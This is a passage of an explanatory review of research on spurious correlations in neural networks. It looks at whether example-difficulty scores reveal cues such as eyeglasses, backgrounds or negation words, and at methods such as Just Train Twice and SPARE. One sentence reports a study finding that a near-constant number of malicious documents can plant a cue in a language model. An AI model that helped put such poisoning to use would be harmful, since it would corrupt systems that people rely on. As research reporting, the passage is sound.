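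Scores also change from one run to the next. Kwok and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 samples by their average scores over five runs and compared that ranking with one from another five runs. The typical sample moved 1,500 to 5,000 places in a list of 50,000 (3 to 10% of the dataset), depending on the score. Hard samples generally varied more than easy ones.

More reassuringly, *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) found that prediction depth was highly consistent between runs and between similar networks. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared many different models on ImageNet. All of them learned the same 48.2% of the images and misclassified the same 14.3%, so they differed only on the remaining 37.5%. These figures describe final predictions rather than scores early in training, but they fit the idea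 that the broad order of difficulty is more stable than an individual sample's place in it.

The difficulty comparison counts large groups of samples, so the scores need only rank them roughly correctly. Noise still matters because it tends to make both groups look more evenly spread than they are. Li and Ni estimated that only 55% of the variance in CIFAR-10 scores is repeatable. If that figure applies here and the noise is unrelated to the cue, the gap between carriers and other samples, measured in standard deviations, shrinks to √0.55, or about 74%, of its noise-free size. Averaging ten runs would raise that to about 96%. Mulchandani and Kim do not mention averaging, so some of the evenness they found may come from noise in the scores.

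More training runs are the right way to reduce noise in difficulty scores for image classifiers, but other kinds of difficulty score have other sources of noise. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines difficulty labels for problems used to train language models, which are based on how a model does over multiple sampled answers. Labelling the problems twice with the same model and 32 answers each time gave sets with an overlap of 0.798, where 1 means identical. The overlap between separately trained models was 0.751, so about 81% of the disagreement appeared without any retraining. Sampling more answers reduced this disagreement. Repeating the measurement on one trained image classifier would not help, because it gives the same probabilities for the same image each time.

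Repeated runs may matter most for weak cues. In another experiment, Murali and colleagues joined pairs of images so that one half was the core feature and the other was an equally predictive spurious feature. When the spurious half was much easier, networks relied on it and did no better than chance once it was blanked out. When the two halves were closer in difficulty, with average depths of 1.1 and 2.2, accuracy without the spurious half averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 20 points over four runs. Some networks had learned much more of the core feature than others, so a difficulty comparison from one network might not hold for another.

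### Why the check can't find an unknown cue

To compare samples with and without a feature, a researcher must already know which samples have it. Mulchandani and Kim knew this because they drew the lines themselves, had CelebA's labels for eyeglasses, and could find negation words with a text search. Researchers can therefore use the check to verify that a feature they already know about is unidentifiable, but not to discover new ones.

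Someone who suspects a cue but has no labels for it can sometimes create them. Murali and colleagues had no record of which patients in their X-ray collection had chest drains. They worked with radiologists to list terms for chest drains, searched for those terms in the reports of another collection, and trained a network on that collection's X-rays to detect drains. They then ran the network on their own images.

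The check is most useful when only some samples are labelled for the spurious feature. A researcher who suspects glasses are a problem could hand-label a random sample of photographs, large enough to include a few hundred with glasses, and compare their difficulty scores with those of other photographs in the same class. If the photographs with glasses were clearly easier, the scores could help find more of them in the rest of the dataset. If they were spread evenly across the range of difficulty, building a glasses detector would be a better use of time.

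Murali and colleagues also suggest a way to notice a problem without labels for the cue. They look at how difficulty is distributed across the whole training set and treat a large peak of very easy samples as suspicious when the task should be hard. Detecting a collapsed lung, for example, is hard even for radiologists. They then use heat maps to see which part of the image the network responds to. In their experiments, the peak was visible within two epochs. The method requires a good guess about how hard the task should be and a cue strong enough to make many samples easy. A cue like the weak line in CIFAR-10S would not produce such a peak, because samples with the line are as likely to be hard as easy.

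## Why does a strong spurious feature show up in difficulty scores when a weaker one does not?

A difficulty score reflects what the model has learned by the time of scoring. If it has learned the background but not yet the bird, it will fit a waterbird on a lake well and a waterbird in a bamboo forest badly, however clear the two birds are. Sorting by difficulty then mostly sorts the pictures by background. If the model learns the bird as quickly as the background, the score also depends on how clear the bird is, so lake and forest pictures are mixed together in the sorted list.

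Fazla and Hashemi observed the first case in a Waterbirds network. Every few epochs, they recorded its average output for whole pictures of landbirds on land, for the birds alone and for the backgrounds alone. The output for the backgrounds settled much sooner than the output for the birds.

### The strength condition

The explanation uses a simplified model of training with two labels, +1 and −1. Every sample has a spurious feature that points to one of the labels. The share of samples in which it points to the correct label is α, which is 0.95 in Waterbirds. The strengths of the spurious and core features, β_s and β_c, are separate from α and describe how quickly the network's output responds to each feature.

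At the start of training, the network on average favours neither label, so every sample pushes the output towards its own label equally hard. All samples push in the same direction on the core feature, but on the spurious feature a share α push one way and 1 − α push the other, leaving a net push of 2α − 1.

The margin is the network's output multiplied by the true label, so it is positive when the prediction is right. It starts at zero on average, and its early growth is

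samples whose cue agrees with the label: ½ [β_c + β_s(2α − 1)]

all other samples: ½ [β_c − β_s(2α − 1)]

The second expression is negative when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

Fazla and Hashemi's theorem says that if this condition holds, there is a period at the start of training when the expected loss is below log 2 for the agreeing samples and above log 2 for the rest. Log 2, about 0.69, is the loss of a model that gives each label a probability of one half. (Strictly, the proof uses the loss at the average margin, where the average is over random starting parameters.)

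Suppose β_s = 2 and β_c = 1. The table shows the growth rates for three values of α, and the losses at time 0.5 if the margins kept growing at those rates.

| α | β_s(2α − 1) | Growth, agreeing samples | Growth, the rest | Loss, agreeing samples | Loss, the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.8 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

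At α = 0.95 the condition holds, and the model gets worse at the samples that the cue misleads before it gets better. At α = 0.7 the condition fails, because 0.8 is less than 1. With these strengths, the condition holds only when α is above 0.75.

The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, which makes training easy to describe exactly, and starting parameters that are symmetric around zero. It also assumes that separate parts of the network process the core and spurious features, that their outputs are added together, and that each feature is equally strong in every sample. Real networks share most of their parameters between features, so the condition helps identify what matters but isn't a formula for predicting results on photographs. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the early period lasts, and that period could end before the first epoch does.

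Fazla and Hashemi tested the condition on artificial data with a linear model. They varied the ratio β_s/β_c and α, recorded the highest loss among the misled samples, and found that the behaviour changed at the predicted boundary. This supports the general pattern but is not an exact test, because they multiplied the inputs by the strengths, which makes a linear model's output depend on the square of each strength. By the theorem's definition, the boundary should then be at β_s²(2α − 1) = β_c².

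### When the condition fails

When the condition fails, the theorem's guarantee no longer holds, but the cue may still be spread unevenly across difficulty. At α = 0.7 the loss falls for every sample, but more slowly for the misled ones. If all samples had the same feature strengths, sorting by loss would still separate the two sets perfectly. In this model the gap disappears only if α = 0.5 or β_s = 0.

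An even-looking spread therefore needs another explanation, most likely variation in the core feature. In a second version of Fazla and Hashemi's model, feature strengths differ between samples. A misled sample's loss then rises early only if its cue is strong enough relative to its core feature, so some misled samples are easy from the start.

An invented example shows how this blurs the difference. The core strength varies evenly between 0.2 and 1.8, with an average of 1, and the cue is equally strong in every sample. If β_s(2α − 1) is 0.8, the margins of the agreeing samples grow at rates between 0.5 and 1.3, and those of the disagreeing samples at rates between −0.3 and 0.5. The two ranges meet only at 0.5, even though the condition fails for the average sample. If β_s(2α − 1) is only 0.1, the ranges are 0.15 to 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.85, and seven eighths of the agreeing samples fall within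 the range of the disagreeing ones.

The difficulty comparison depends on how large the cue's effect is relative to the natural variation in difficulty. The strength condition instead compares the cue with the average core feature, so a setting can fail the condition and still be identifiable.

### A cue in only part of one class

The model fits Waterbirds well because every picture has a background that points to one of the labels. It fits the eyeglasses data badly because glasses point to the male class, but a face without glasses doesn't clearly point to either class. To use the model, we would have to count the absence of glasses as a cue for "woman". Then α would be 0.75 in the 50% version, and glasses would have to be more than twice as strong as the core feature. In the 10% version, α would be 0.55, and glasses would have to be more than 10 times as strong.

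A closer match comes from Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*. They study a network with two layers, which behaves almost like a linear model early in training. They prove that a spurious feature's contribution to the output then grows in proportion to

(size of the feature)² × (carriers in the class − carriers in the other class) / (all samples)

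The core feature's contribution follows the same formula, with the number of samples in the class replacing the difference in the number of carriers. If "strength" means squared size, a cue contributes as much as the core feature when its strength relative to the core feature equals the class size divided by the difference in the number of carriers. The table lists this ratio, calculated from the group sizes.

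| Cue and class | Difference in carriers, as a share of the class | Relative strength needed |
|---|---|---|
| Land background, landbirds | 93% | 1.07 |
| Water background, waterbirds | 78% | 1.27 |
| Eyeglasses, men, 50% version | 50% | 2 |
| Eyeglasses, men, 10% version | 10% | 10 |

For a cue found in only one class, the share in the middle column is its coverage. The thresholds for glasses are the same as before, but we no longer have to assume that a bare face suggests a woman. A background needs to be only slightly stronger than the bird to dominate early training, while glasses worn by a tenth of the men would have to be ten times as strong as the rest of the face.

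The formula also helps explain why negation words are identifiable in MultiNLI at 16% coverage. If it carries over to three classes, a negation word would need to be roughly seven times as strong as whatever else marks a contradiction to be identifiable. This is plausible because negation is an easy cue and the task is hard.

The lack of women with glasses in the training set also narrows the gap, because glasses can only lower the loss of the men who wear them. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the cue lowers the loss of most samples and raises the loss of the rest.

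Yang and colleagues also show that the groups can be told apart only when the larger outnumbers the smaller by more than the noise in the model's output. Part of that noise comes from variation in the core feature and depends on the size of the whole class, so halving a cue's coverage halves its effect on the output but leaves this part of the noise unchanged. This is the best available explanation for why samples with a low-coverage cue can be spread evenly across difficulty scores while the model still learns the cue.

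A cue can also take over slightly later in training, after the nearly linear phase ends. Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes are balanced and few samples lack the cue, the core feature's contribution for samples with the cue is at most about √2 times R_s/R_c, where R_s and R_c measure how much the spurious and core features vary relative to their size. If the spurious feature is ten times as consistent as the core feature, this limit is about 0.14, on a scale where a fully confident output is 1. But the result assumes that nearly the whole class has the cue, so it doesn't apply to the eyeglasses data either.

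### Three methods that relied on early sorting

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers developed several methods that use this early sorting to guess each sample's group. Three of them show what happens when the sorting becomes weaker.

Just Train Twice, the method of Liu and colleagues, treats the first model's errors as a list of samples that lack the cue. The list was much better for Waterbirds than for MultiNLI. In Waterbirds, it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These made up 19.1% of the list but 1.2% of the training set. In MultiNLI, it contained 67.1% of the worst group, neutral sentence pairs with a negation word, but these made up only 2.2% of the list and 1.0% of the training set. Worst-group accuracy rose by 14.1 points on Waterbirds and by 4.7 points on MultiNLI.

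In *Correct-N-Contrast*, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) use the first model's predictions as a stand-in for the spurious feature. If the model labels a picture "waterbird", they assume the picture has a water background. They then train a second model to give similar representations to samples with the same label but different predictions, and different representations to samples with the same prediction but different labels. The second model learns to group a duck on a lake with a duck in a forest. On the usual CelebA hair task, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.8%, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice.

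SPARE, which Yang and colleagues built on their analysis, divides each class into clusters according to the model's output in the first epoch or two. It then trains more often on samples from small clusters. In one comparison on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 91.6%, while Just Train Twice reached 83.1%.

SPARE also found a cue that nobody had labelled. Yang and colleagues applied it to photographs in nine broad classes and looked at the clusters from a few early epochs. One cluster of insects consisted largely of pictures with green leaves, and the model was mistaking frogs for insects. SPARE raised accuracy on the affected frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%. This is good evidence that early sorting can reveal a strong cue that nobody knew about.

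However, the timing has to be right, and *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* points out that researchers usually need validation data with group labels to find the right epoch. When Liu and colleagues tuned their method for average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, below that of standard training.

### How the three methods lose their signal

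When the cue is weaker, as in the earlier example with α = 0.7, every margin grows from the start, so the model soon classifies most samples correctly, including those that the cue misleads. The remaining errors come from core features that are hard to learn or from rare labels, so they provide little information about the cue.

Correct-N-Contrast has a similar problem. It needs samples with the same label but different predictions, and a model that gets nearly every label right provides very few. To test how the strength of a spurious correlation affects what a network learns, Zhang and colleagues coloured handwritten digits and varied how often each class had its own colour. The network represented the images mainly by colour when 95% of the digits had their class's colour, and by digit when the colours were random. Between these extremes, its representations held more information about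 colour as the correlation grew stronger.

SPARE should keep working longer because it uses the size of the gap between outputs, and this gap remains after the strength condition fails. It should stop working once the gap is small compared with the variation caused by the core feature.

Mulchandani and Kim say that all three methods fail when the spurious signal is not much stronger than the core one. Their evidence is strongest for the two methods other than SPARE. Both train their first model with strong weight decay, which didn't separate the men with glasses from the men without. For SPARE, the evidence is the even spread of difficulty scores. With two classes, the difficulty score depends only on the predicted probability, so if the scores are spread evenly within a class, clustering the predictions from the same epoch can't work either. But they computed the eyeglasses scores at epoch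 10, and SPARE clusters earlier.

These methods do not always work, even when the cue is strongly correlated with the label. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained networks on strings of +1s and −1s, where one set of positions determined the label and another set, the spurious cue, was only correlated with it. In some of the tasks, both features had a staircase structure, which networks can learn in steps from simple to complex. In those tasks, the networks learned the two features at the same time, even when the cue agreed with the label in 90% of samples. Qiu and colleagues conclude that methods that expect networks to learn the cue first can fail completely.

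Their experiments also support a threshold. Strengthening the spurious correlation made little difference to how long the model took to learn the core feature until the correlation passed a certain level, after which the time rose sharply. One reason they suggest is that the spurious feature gets a larger push than the core feature only above some level of correlation, as in Fazla and Hashemi's condition.

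### Scoring the two features separately

Even when a strong cue dominates the difficulty scores, researchers may want to know how hard the core feature is. Fazla and Hashemi's two-stage score is meant to measure the cue and the core feature separately, without group labels.

In the first stage, they train a model to rely on the cue. After each epoch, they give every sample a new weight:

weight = exp(−loss / median loss)

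A sample with almost no loss gets a weight near 1, one with the median loss gets 0.37, and one with three times the median gets 0.05. The cue makes samples easy early on, so the model trains more and more on samples whose cue agrees with their label. This stage lasts a tenth as long as normal training.

The second stage freezes the first model and trains another, adding the logarithm of the first model's probabilities to the second model's output. The second model has little to learn from a sample if the first gives the right label a probability of 0.95, but it has to correct a large error if that probability is 0.05. It therefore learns mostly from samples where the cue is misleading, which pushes it towards the core feature. Each sample's average loss under the first model is its spurious difficulty, and its average loss under the second is its core difficulty.

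As a check, Fazla and Hashemi compared the first score with scores from two models, one trained only on Waterbirds backgrounds and one only on the birds. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists in exact proportion, was 0.823 for the background model and 0.568 for the bird model. Because losses are never negative, even unrelated scores would have some similarity, so the difference between the two figures is better evidence than either alone.

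They then used the scores to choose 10% of the training data. They first took samples with high spurious difficulty, which mostly lack a helpful cue, and filled any remaining places with samples from across the range of core difficulty. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of models trained on these subsets and on three alternatives. Each of the four datasets has one spurious feature, which is the background in Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B (cars in a city or the country), the colour in the coloured digits, and the indoor or outdoor setting in MetaShift.

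| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All samples, classes weighted equally | 81.15% | 56.61% | 73.15% | 66.00% |
| Hardest 10% by ordinary difficulty score | 88.13% | 52.67% | 35.19% | 28.53% |
| 10% chosen by two-stage score | 91.91% | 83.37% | 79.40% | 84.27% |
| 10% chosen with true group labels | 92.67% | 71.68% | 70.14% | 84.00% |
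| Share of samples where cue and label agree (α) | 0.950 | 0.995 | 0.882 | 0.950 |

On Waterbirds, the two-stage score does only a little better than taking the hardest samples. Ten percent of that training set is about 480 images, enough to include all 240 birds on the wrong background and as many others, so any score that ranks those 240 birds highly will produce a fairly balanced subset. The advantage is much larger on the other datasets, where the ordinary score works badly. Training on the subset also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds, from 97.97% with all the data to 92.83%.

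The two-stage score is unlikely to solve the problem of unidentifiable features, because its first stage also needs a cue strong enough for the model to learn first. If the easiest samples are easy because of their core features, giving them more weight teaches the first model those features, and the second stage then pushes the second model away from them. Fazla and Hashemi tested the method only on datasets where the cue agrees with the label in at least 88% of samples.

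## How can a feature that leaves no trace in difficulty still change predictions?

Mulchandani and Kim also trained their eyeglasses model on a version of the CelebA data in which nobody wore glasses. It still labelled most women with glasses correctly, so glasses alone don't make it mistake a woman for a man. When 10% of the men in the training data wore glasses, accuracy on women with glasses fell sharply, and it was also low when 50% did. The model must have learned to associate glasses with men from the men who wore them, although we can't identify those men from its difficulty scores.

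The cue can still change predictions partly because it agrees with the core feature in training but conflicts with it in the test. Suppose a model adds up its evidence z for the right label and turns it into a probability, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A man's face supplies evidence of 3, and his glasses add 1. The probability of "man" rises from 0.95 to 0.98, which lowers his difficulty score by only 0.04. In the test, a woman's face supplies evidence of 0.5 for "woman", and her glasses subtract 1. The probability of the right label falls from 0.62 to 0.38, so the model misclassifies her.

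A cue that weak would change the prediction only for borderline faces, so it can't account for a large drop in accuracy. Mulchandani and Kim argue that the model learns most of its reliance on the cue from a few carriers whose core features are hard to learn.

### A cue in 100 samples

To test this, researchers ranked the plain images of one CIFAR-10 class by difficulty, then drew the spurious line on either the 100 easiest or the 100 hardest. Those 100 images make up 2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set. They did this with lines of three widths.

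The network made almost no spurious misclassifications by the end of training when the line was in the easiest images, even at its widest, but the rate came close to 100% when the line was in the hardest images. Even the narrowest line did much more harm in hard images than in easy ones.

They also tried groups of 100 images between these extremes, and the errors rose faster than linearly with difficulty. However, they plotted the errors against each group's difficulty rank. If the difficulty scores climb steeply towards the hard end, that would explain some of the curve.

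The MultiNLI version of the experiment used a word instead of a line. Mulchandani and Kim removed every training pair with a negation word and scored the remaining 191,504. They then added "never" to the end of 100 contradictions, about one in 1,900 of the remaining pairs. For the test, they added it to pairs from the other two classes.

| Training contradictions with "never" | Worst-group accuracy |
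|---|---|
| None | 67.42% |
| The 100 easiest | 55.22% |
| The 100 hardest | 1.04% |

The hardest pairs caused a drop of 66 points, but even the easiest caused a drop of 12. Mulchandani and Kim therefore go too far when they conclude that samples with simple core features do not contribute to spurious correlations. Their conclusion fits the CIFAR-10S result but not this one.

Wrong labels could also explain some of the difference. The 100 hardest contradictions are the top 0.17% of their class, and Paul and colleagues found wrong labels among the highest-scoring images in their data. A pair mislabelled as a contradiction has no core feature to support that label, so the model can fit it only by using "never" or by memorising the pair's wording. Repeating the experiment after checking the labels of the hardest samples would show how much of the harm comes from samples that are difficult but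 correctly labelled.

These experiments also don't show that a cue can do this much harm and remain unidentifiable. Mulchandani and Kim scored the samples before adding the cue and don't report scores with it in place. If the network relied on the line so heavily, the 100 hard images may have become easy, and comparing difficulty might then have found them. The error rate was 13.76% in the CIFAR-10S dataset where the carriers were spread evenly.

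### Why hard samples teach the cue

A logistic model shows why a hard carrier has more influence. Let the evidence for the right label be

z = core evidence + w × a

where a is 1 if the sample has the cue and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight that the model gives the cue. The probability of the right label is p = σ(z) and the loss is −log p. Gradient descent changes w in the direction that lowers the loss, and the push from one sample is

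−∂loss/∂w = (1 − p) × a

Samples without the cue contribute nothing to the gradient for w. Among samples with the cue, an easy one with p = 0.95 contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.05, and a hard one with p = 0.4 contributes 0.6, which is 12 times as much.

With two classes, 1 − p is the difficulty score divided by √2, so a carrier's score measures how strongly it pushes the cue's weight. Paul and colleagues derived their score from similar reasoning. With any number of classes, the push on the network's outputs is the error p − y with its sign reversed, and the score is the length of that error. Paul and colleagues also prove that removing a sample from a training step changes how fast the loss falls on any other sample by at most a constant times the size of the removed sample's gradient. This is an upper limit because large pushes from different samples can cancel out. In the CelebA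 and CIFAR-10S experiments, though, the carriers all belong to one class, so in the logistic model they all push the cue's weight in the same direction.

The factor of 12 applies to a single moment in training. The gap can widen over a whole run, because easy samples soon stop increasing the cue's weight while hard ones keep increasing it until the model fits them. Suppose the model trains until its carriers reach p = 0.95, which takes total evidence of 2.94, and that their core evidence stays fixed. The table shows the cue weight this requires and how the model then treats a test sample from the other class that has the cue and core evidence of 4 for its own label.

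| Core evidence in the carriers | Cue weight needed | Probability of the right label for the test sample |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 96% |
| 0 | 2.94 | 74% |
| −2 | 4.94 | 28% |

A sample with negative core evidence looks more like the other class. To fit it, the model has to rely on the cue enough to override the core feature, and the cue will then also override the core feature in the test. In this invented example, the harm also grows faster than linearly as the samples that carry the cue get harder.

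A real network can also fit each hard image using details unique to that image. But only one image contributes to the gradient for those details, while all 100 contribute to the gradient for the line, so the network will tend to learn the line sooner.

The same model partly explains what happened when the easiest images carried the line. The network learned the line from them in the first couple of epochs and made many spurious misclassifications during the first half of training, but these errors largely disappeared in the second half. Early in training, the network is unsure about every sample, so easy images with the line contribute about as much to learning it as difficult ones do. Once the core feature fits the easy images, 1 − p is close to zero and they contribute almost nothing.

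That explains why the cue stops gaining weight, but not why errors drop, since no training image pushes the weight down. Errors most likely drop because the core evidence keeps growing. A cue weight of 2 outweighs core evidence of 1 but not core evidence of 5. Weight decay may also help by shrinking a weight that no sample is pushing up. The training schedule could contribute too, because Mulchandani and Kim cut the size of the training steps to a tenth at epoch 80 of 160.

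*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes a similar sequence for coloured digits. The network learns colour quickly at first, and the digit becomes dominant only later, though noise in the data can keep colour dominant. This is consistent with the result for the hardest CIFAR-10 images, where spurious misclassifications stayed level or rose in the second half of training.

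### Deleting carriers from the eyeglasses data

If a few difficult samples that carry the cue cause most of the harm, deleting them should undo it. Mulchandani and Kim tested this in CelebA, where they knew which men wore glasses. They ranked the images of these men by difficulty, deleted some and retrained the model.

Deleting the hardest 10% restored much of the lost accuracy on women with glasses, but deleting up to 97% of the men with glasses, starting with the easiest, did not improve it. Overall test accuracy did not fall much in either case. In MultiNLI too, deleting hard samples with negation words raised worst-group accuracy, but deleting easy ones did not.

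It isn't clear which version of the eyeglasses data this experiment used. The paper reports that the hardest 10% of carriers made up 1% of the training set, but if the classes were equal in size, they would make up 2.5% in the 50% version and 0.5% in the 10% version. If the experiment used the 50% version, the 75 hardest men with glasses were enough to keep accuracy as low as it was with all 2,500, while the 2,250 easiest did much less harm.

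Numbers like these help explain why the difficulty comparison can miss a harmful cue. The comparison counts every carrier equally, and 75 men are only 3% of the carriers. Even if the cue moved all of them from the hardest quartile to the easiest, the shares would change only from 25% each to 22% and 28%. A statistical test would detect that change, but a reader could easily overlook it on a bar chart. The difficulty scores also come from epoch 10 of 25, so they can't reflect any reliance on glasses that the model develops later.

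One weakness of the deletion experiment is that the model scored the photographs with the glasses already in them. Mulchandani and Kim answer that their spurious features vary very little, so the ranking among samples that carry the feature mostly reflects the core feature. That is true of a line of identical pixels or the word "never", but less so of glasses, because dark glasses hide more of the face than a rimless pair and are easier to see. The hardest 10% may therefore include many of the men with the most conspicuous glasses, and deleting them would weaken the cue as well as remove hard faces. Comparing men with similar glasses would separate these two effects.

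Later work has built on this result more than tested it. Fazla and Hashemi cite it as a reason to exclude samples that combine an easy cue with a hard core feature when selecting larger subsets of the training data. They don't repeat the 100-sample experiment, but their core difficulty score would help anyone trying it on Waterbirds. For the 100 images it ranks hardest, the score has a cosine similarity of 0.918 with scores from a model trained on the birds alone.

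### How few samples are enough?

*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) showed before Mulchandani and Kim that a network can learn a cue from very few samples. In a real example it cites from earlier research, a face dataset contained a picture of Tony Blair in front of a pink background. The classifier then gave "Tony Blair" a higher probability for any picture with a pink background.

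In their own experiments, they added a fixed pattern to randomly chosen training images of one class, using three datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images each. They then measured how often adding the pattern to a test image raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1. When the pattern was strong random noise across the whole image, one to three training samples with the pattern were enough to raise this rate significantly in all six combinations of dataset and class. Small patterns confined to one part of the image generally had less effect.

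The carriers were chosen at random, so these results are evidence against the claim that a model needs hard carriers to learn a cue at all. But a rise of 0.1 in probability often leaves the prediction unchanged. Test accuracy on images with the pattern began to fall further only at around 10 to 100 carriers, and a random sample of 100 will usually include some hard ones. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

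Yang and colleagues also tested natural cues, using photographs of sixty kinds of object in six contexts, such as autumn or water. They removed one context from the training set, put back a few images of a single class in that context, and counted how many test images of other classes in the same context the network assigned to that class. Putting back ten images, about 0.02% of the data, had a significant effect in five of nine trials. This is good evidence that rare natural cues can change predictions but often don't.

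One reason for the mixed result may be that natural cues vary. The spurious line is the same in every image, but no two autumn scenes are alike. Yang and colleagues analyse the effect of this variation in a linear regression model where only one class has the cue. When coverage is low, their model implies that the cue shifts the output by approximately

shift = N × K / (1 + K), where K = ½ × coverage × (size of the cue)² / (variance of the cue)

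N is the share of the core feature's total variation that is noise. If the cue's squared size is 10,000 times its variance, then at 2% coverage K is 100 and the cue has 99% of its maximum effect. If the ratio is only 10, then at the same coverage K is 0.1 and the effect is 9% of the maximum. A perfectly uniform cue has its full effect at any coverage above zero, which is why a handful of samples can be enough for a planted line or word.

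The formula also fits the idea that a cue does more harm when the core feature is hard to learn. If the core feature has no noise, N is zero and the cue has no effect at any coverage. Yang and colleagues do not claim that their analysis carries over to neural networks, but the analysis suggests that experiments with planted cues overstate how easily a network learns a rare natural cue.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of malicious documents an attacker needs to plant a cue in a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (pieces of text). A small share of the training data can therefore still have a large effect, at least when someone has designed those samples to be learned.

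Yang and colleagues tried several remedies. Stronger weight decay and random noise added to the inputs both reduced reliance on the cue with little loss of ordinary accuracy, but no method eliminated that reliance completely.

### The role of memorisation

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) explains the harm differently. In its simplified data, each input contains a core feature, a misleading cue that agrees with the label in 90% of training samples, and random details unique to that input. The cue is larger than the core feature, so the model learns it faster.

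When Bayat and colleagues left out the details unique to each sample, the model first relied on the cue, but it could not fit the remaining 10% of samples that way. It had to switch to the core feature, and it then did well on new data. When the details were included, the model could memorise the 10% individually. Its training loss fell to zero, which left no error to push it towards the core feature. Bayat and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a linear model in this setting ends up labelling new samples by the cue alone.

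There is some evidence that real networks do this. On Waterbirds, Bayat and colleagues estimated how much a network's confidence in each training image depended on having trained on that image, and found that the dependence was greater for birds on the wrong background. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of switching off up to three channels (groups of related units) in a Waterbirds network. Training accuracy changed by as much as 12 points for birds on the wrong background, but by at most about 2 points for the others. Test accuracy on the rare groups stayed fairly stable, which suggests that those channels mainly stored individual training images. However, even with all channels on, the network correctly classified only 48% of its training landbirds on water, so it had memorised that group only partly.

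This account doesn't transfer directly to the eyeglasses data, where no training sample contradicts the cue, so the model has no such exceptions to memorise. Memorisation might even reduce the harm there. If the model fitted a hard photograph of a man with glasses using some other detail in it, 1 − p would shrink and the photograph would stop strengthening the model's reliance on the cue.

The two accounts do share the principle that a model learns little from a sample it already fits. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that when a cue is common, the model uses it to fit most samples confidently, their loss flattens out, and little gradient remains for learning the core feature. In the eyeglasses data, glasses can directly help the model fit at most 2,500 of the 10,000 people. The model still has to learn to tell the other 7,500 apart by their faces, so it can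 be accurate on people without glasses but unreliable on women who wear them.

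## What changes when several spurious features overlap?

Eyeglasses and drawn lines are convenient to study because a researcher can look at one cue at a time, whereas most photographs contain several. A picture of a skier usually shows snow, often with trees and hills, and a network could learn to associate any of these with skis. Mulchandani and Kim count such pictures among their unidentifiable examples, but the overlapping cues make that claim much harder to check.

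*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) collects 15 ImageNet classes with unusually strong spurious cues. Earlier work had examined the five internal features that contributed most to a network's output for each ImageNet class. Most of these were core features, but for these 15 classes all five were spurious. The classes include skis, dog sleds, snorkels, hockey pucks and the space bar of a keyboard. Together they have 19,097 training pictures and 750 validation pictures.

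Moayeri and colleagues also paid workers to outline the objects so that the researchers could test what a network does when the object is missing. One network labelled 94% of the ordinary validation pictures correctly. When the researchers covered each object with a neighbouring patch of the same picture, the network still gave the original label to 67% of them, compared with about 7% for random guessing. The objects tend to be small and off-centre, which probably makes the surroundings easier to learn.

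### Skis and dog sleds

Pictures of skis and dog sleds share four cues: snow, people, trees and hills. In their version of the dataset, Mulchandani and Kim keep 100 randomly chosen ski pictures and 59 dog sled pictures in which these cues are minimal. They leave the other 13 classes unchanged. The test counts how often the network labels a dog sled as skis. The network never labelled skis as a dog sled.

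The choice of dog sled pictures matters because a cue that two classes share can favour one of them only if it is more common in that class. Suppose 90 of the 100 ski pictures have snow, but only 18 of the 59 dog sled pictures do. Then 83% of the snowy pictures in these two classes show skis, and 80% of the others show dog sleds, so a network can use snow to tell the classes apart. It will then tend to mislabel a dog sled on snow. If 90% of both classes had snow, skis would make up 63% of the snowy pictures, the same as their share of all the pictures in the two classes, so snow would not help the network tell them apart.

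Snow would still help rule out the other 13 classes, which affects the difficulty scores. If a network detects snow and divides its probability equally between skis and dog sleds, a ski picture scores 0.71. If it detects no snow and divides its probability equally among all 15 classes, the picture scores 0.97. Snow can therefore make ski pictures easier without causing any of the errors the test counts.

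Another complication is that Mulchandani and Kim start from a network already trained on ImageNet. Hard ImageNet keeps ImageNet's training and validation split, so the network had already been trained on the ski training pictures, with the right label. It had also been trained on the snowy dog sled pictures that Mulchandani and Kim left out. They compute the difficulty scores after one epoch of further training, so the scores may partly reflect what the network learned when snow was common in both classes. The Waterbirds and eyeglasses networks also started from ImageNet, but were then trained on pictures from other collections.

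### Example pictures instead of counts

Mulchandani and Kim conclude that Hard ImageNet pictures with the cues and those without them are both spread uniformly across levels of difficulty. They support this with example pictures from different levels rather than quartile counts.

That is much weaker evidence, because examples can show only that neither kind is missing from part of the range. Here is an invented spread for 100 ski pictures, 40 of which include people:

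| | Easiest quartile | Second | Third | Hardest quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With people | 18 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Without people | 7 | 14 | 18 | 21 |

Every quartile contains several pictures with people and several without, but that does not make the feature unidentifiable. People appear in 72% of the easiest pictures and only 16% of the hardest, so the scores would be very useful for finding the ones with people. MultiNLI is identifiable even though sentence pairs with a negation word also occur in every quartile.

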